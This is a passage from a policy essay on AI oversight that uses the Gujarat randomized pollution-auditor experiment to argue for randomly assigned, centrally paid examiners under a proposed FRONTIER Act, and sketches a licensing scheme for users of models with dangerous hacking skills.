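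Private examiners would give developers only limited protection from political interference. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes the examiners' licences and can order extra assessments of a developer at any time. The Secretary alone decides whether to stop a model. A hostile Secretary could therefore put pressure on both a developer and an examiner that defended it. Private examiners would still make it harder to hide political motives, because the developer would have to publish a redacted version of each regular report, and a favourable one would embarrass a Secretary who blocked the model anyway.

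Speed is a better argument for private examiners. A private firm can hire at market salaries and start work without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. But unlike a government tester, it depends on its clients for income.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the going rate was often too low to cover a proper set of measurements.

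Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly placed 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

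Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so dishonest firms don't fully explain the false reports.

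Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is unusually good evidence because random selection rules out cleaner factories having chosen stricter auditors. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed.

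| Change in Gujarat | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examiner | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer chooses |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | No, though officials must write conflict-of-interest rules | No |
| Random repeat checks | Officials can order a repeat, but need not do so at random | The Commission can run its own tests, but need not do so at random |
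| More pay for accurate work | No, but a bad examiner can lose its licence | No |

American proposals mostly rely on a weaker remedy, a ban on paying examiners according to their findings. The FRONTIER Act has this rule for the yearly audits that large developers would need, and Anthropic's draft bill has a similar one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which again leaves the choice to the developer. Such a ban would have changed little in Gujarat, where auditors had a reason to give false passes even without a bonus, because they knew that a strict report might lose them the next year's contract.

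The threat of losing a licence could help. Suppose that a lenient report keeps a client worth f a year, that the examiner's licence is worth V, and that p is the chance of losing the licence as a result. An examiner that cares only about money will be lenient if

f > pV

If a client is worth $10 million to an examiner and the examiner's licence is worth $50 million, the chance of losing the licence must be above 20% to keep the examiner honest. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need an examiner, so each client would provide a large share of an examiner's income. Officials might also hesitate to close one of only two or three examiners, because its clients would have nowhere else to go.

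The FRONTIER Act has one clever incentive for licensed examiners (IVOs) to report the problems they find. Officials must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked. But the bill also makes IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed, so a careless examiner would face little risk of being sued by victims.

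*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but says oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires developers to keep assessment reports and the material behind them for five years. It would be better to also require a running log of safety tests, because without one a developer could choose what to write down after learning when the examiner was coming.

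Congress could copy most of the Gujarat rules cheaply. Developers could pay their fees to Commerce, which would assign each of them an IVO and change it every two or three years. Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure the same chimney with the same instrument. A second examiner can check whether a model still completes a particular attack, but cannot measure its chance of causing a disaster. Repeat checks are easier for user licences, because a second examiner can look at the same passport, certificate and letter of authority.

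### A complete licence for the hospital engineer

These ideas can be combined in one user licence that would cover only models with dangerous hacking skills, not ordinary chatbots.

| Job | Who does it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the minimum | An international standards body | States what every licence must establish: who the applicant is, who authorised the work, and how the hospital protects its logins |
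| Setting the tests | A national agency | Revises them every six months, using the companies' records of refusals and misuse |
| Choosing the models | The same agency | Lists models that need a licence; companies must report new hacking skills and can restrict them at once |
| Issuing | Licensed private examiners | Check each applicant for a fixed fee, with the agency choosing the examiner at random |
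| Checking the examiners | The agency | Repeats one application in ten and pays more for accurate work |
| Enforcing | AI companies and the government | Companies refuse or suspend users; the government fines companies and prosecutes criminals |

The hospital applies to the agency and pays the fee. The agency picks an examiner, which checks that the hospital exists, that someone with authority over the network has approved the test, and that the engineer knows how to run it safely. The examiner has five working days to decide. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the hospital can appeal to the agency and then to a court.

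Anthropic and OpenAI must both accept the licence as proof of these facts, so the hospital applies only once. Both companies still watch for misuse and can suspend the engineer immediately, but they have to tell her why. The licence ends when she leaves the hospital. If the hospital hires a foreign firm, the agency can accept the firm's home licence as long as that country's examiners have passed a recent audit.

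Repeat checks would add little to the price. If 5,000 hospitals each paid examiners $2,000, checking one application in ten again at the same rate would cost $1 million, or $200 per hospital. An extortionist with a fake security company could no longer look for the most lenient examiner, and he would not know whether a second examiner would check his application.

The licence requirement would probably fail by lasting too long. Suppose the agency lists a model in January, and by October anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as good at hacking. The extortionist no longer needs the listed model, but the hospital still needs a licence for it. Officials have little reason to remove the requirement, since people will blame them if a newly unlisted model is used in an attack. The examiners would also lose their fees. Each listing should therefore expire after a year unless the agency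 publishes evidence that criminals still cannot get the same skill elsewhere. Even then, the agency could easily meet this condition with a weak report every year, and the hospital's engineer would still have to wait for permission to use a model no better at hacking than one the extortionist can download.
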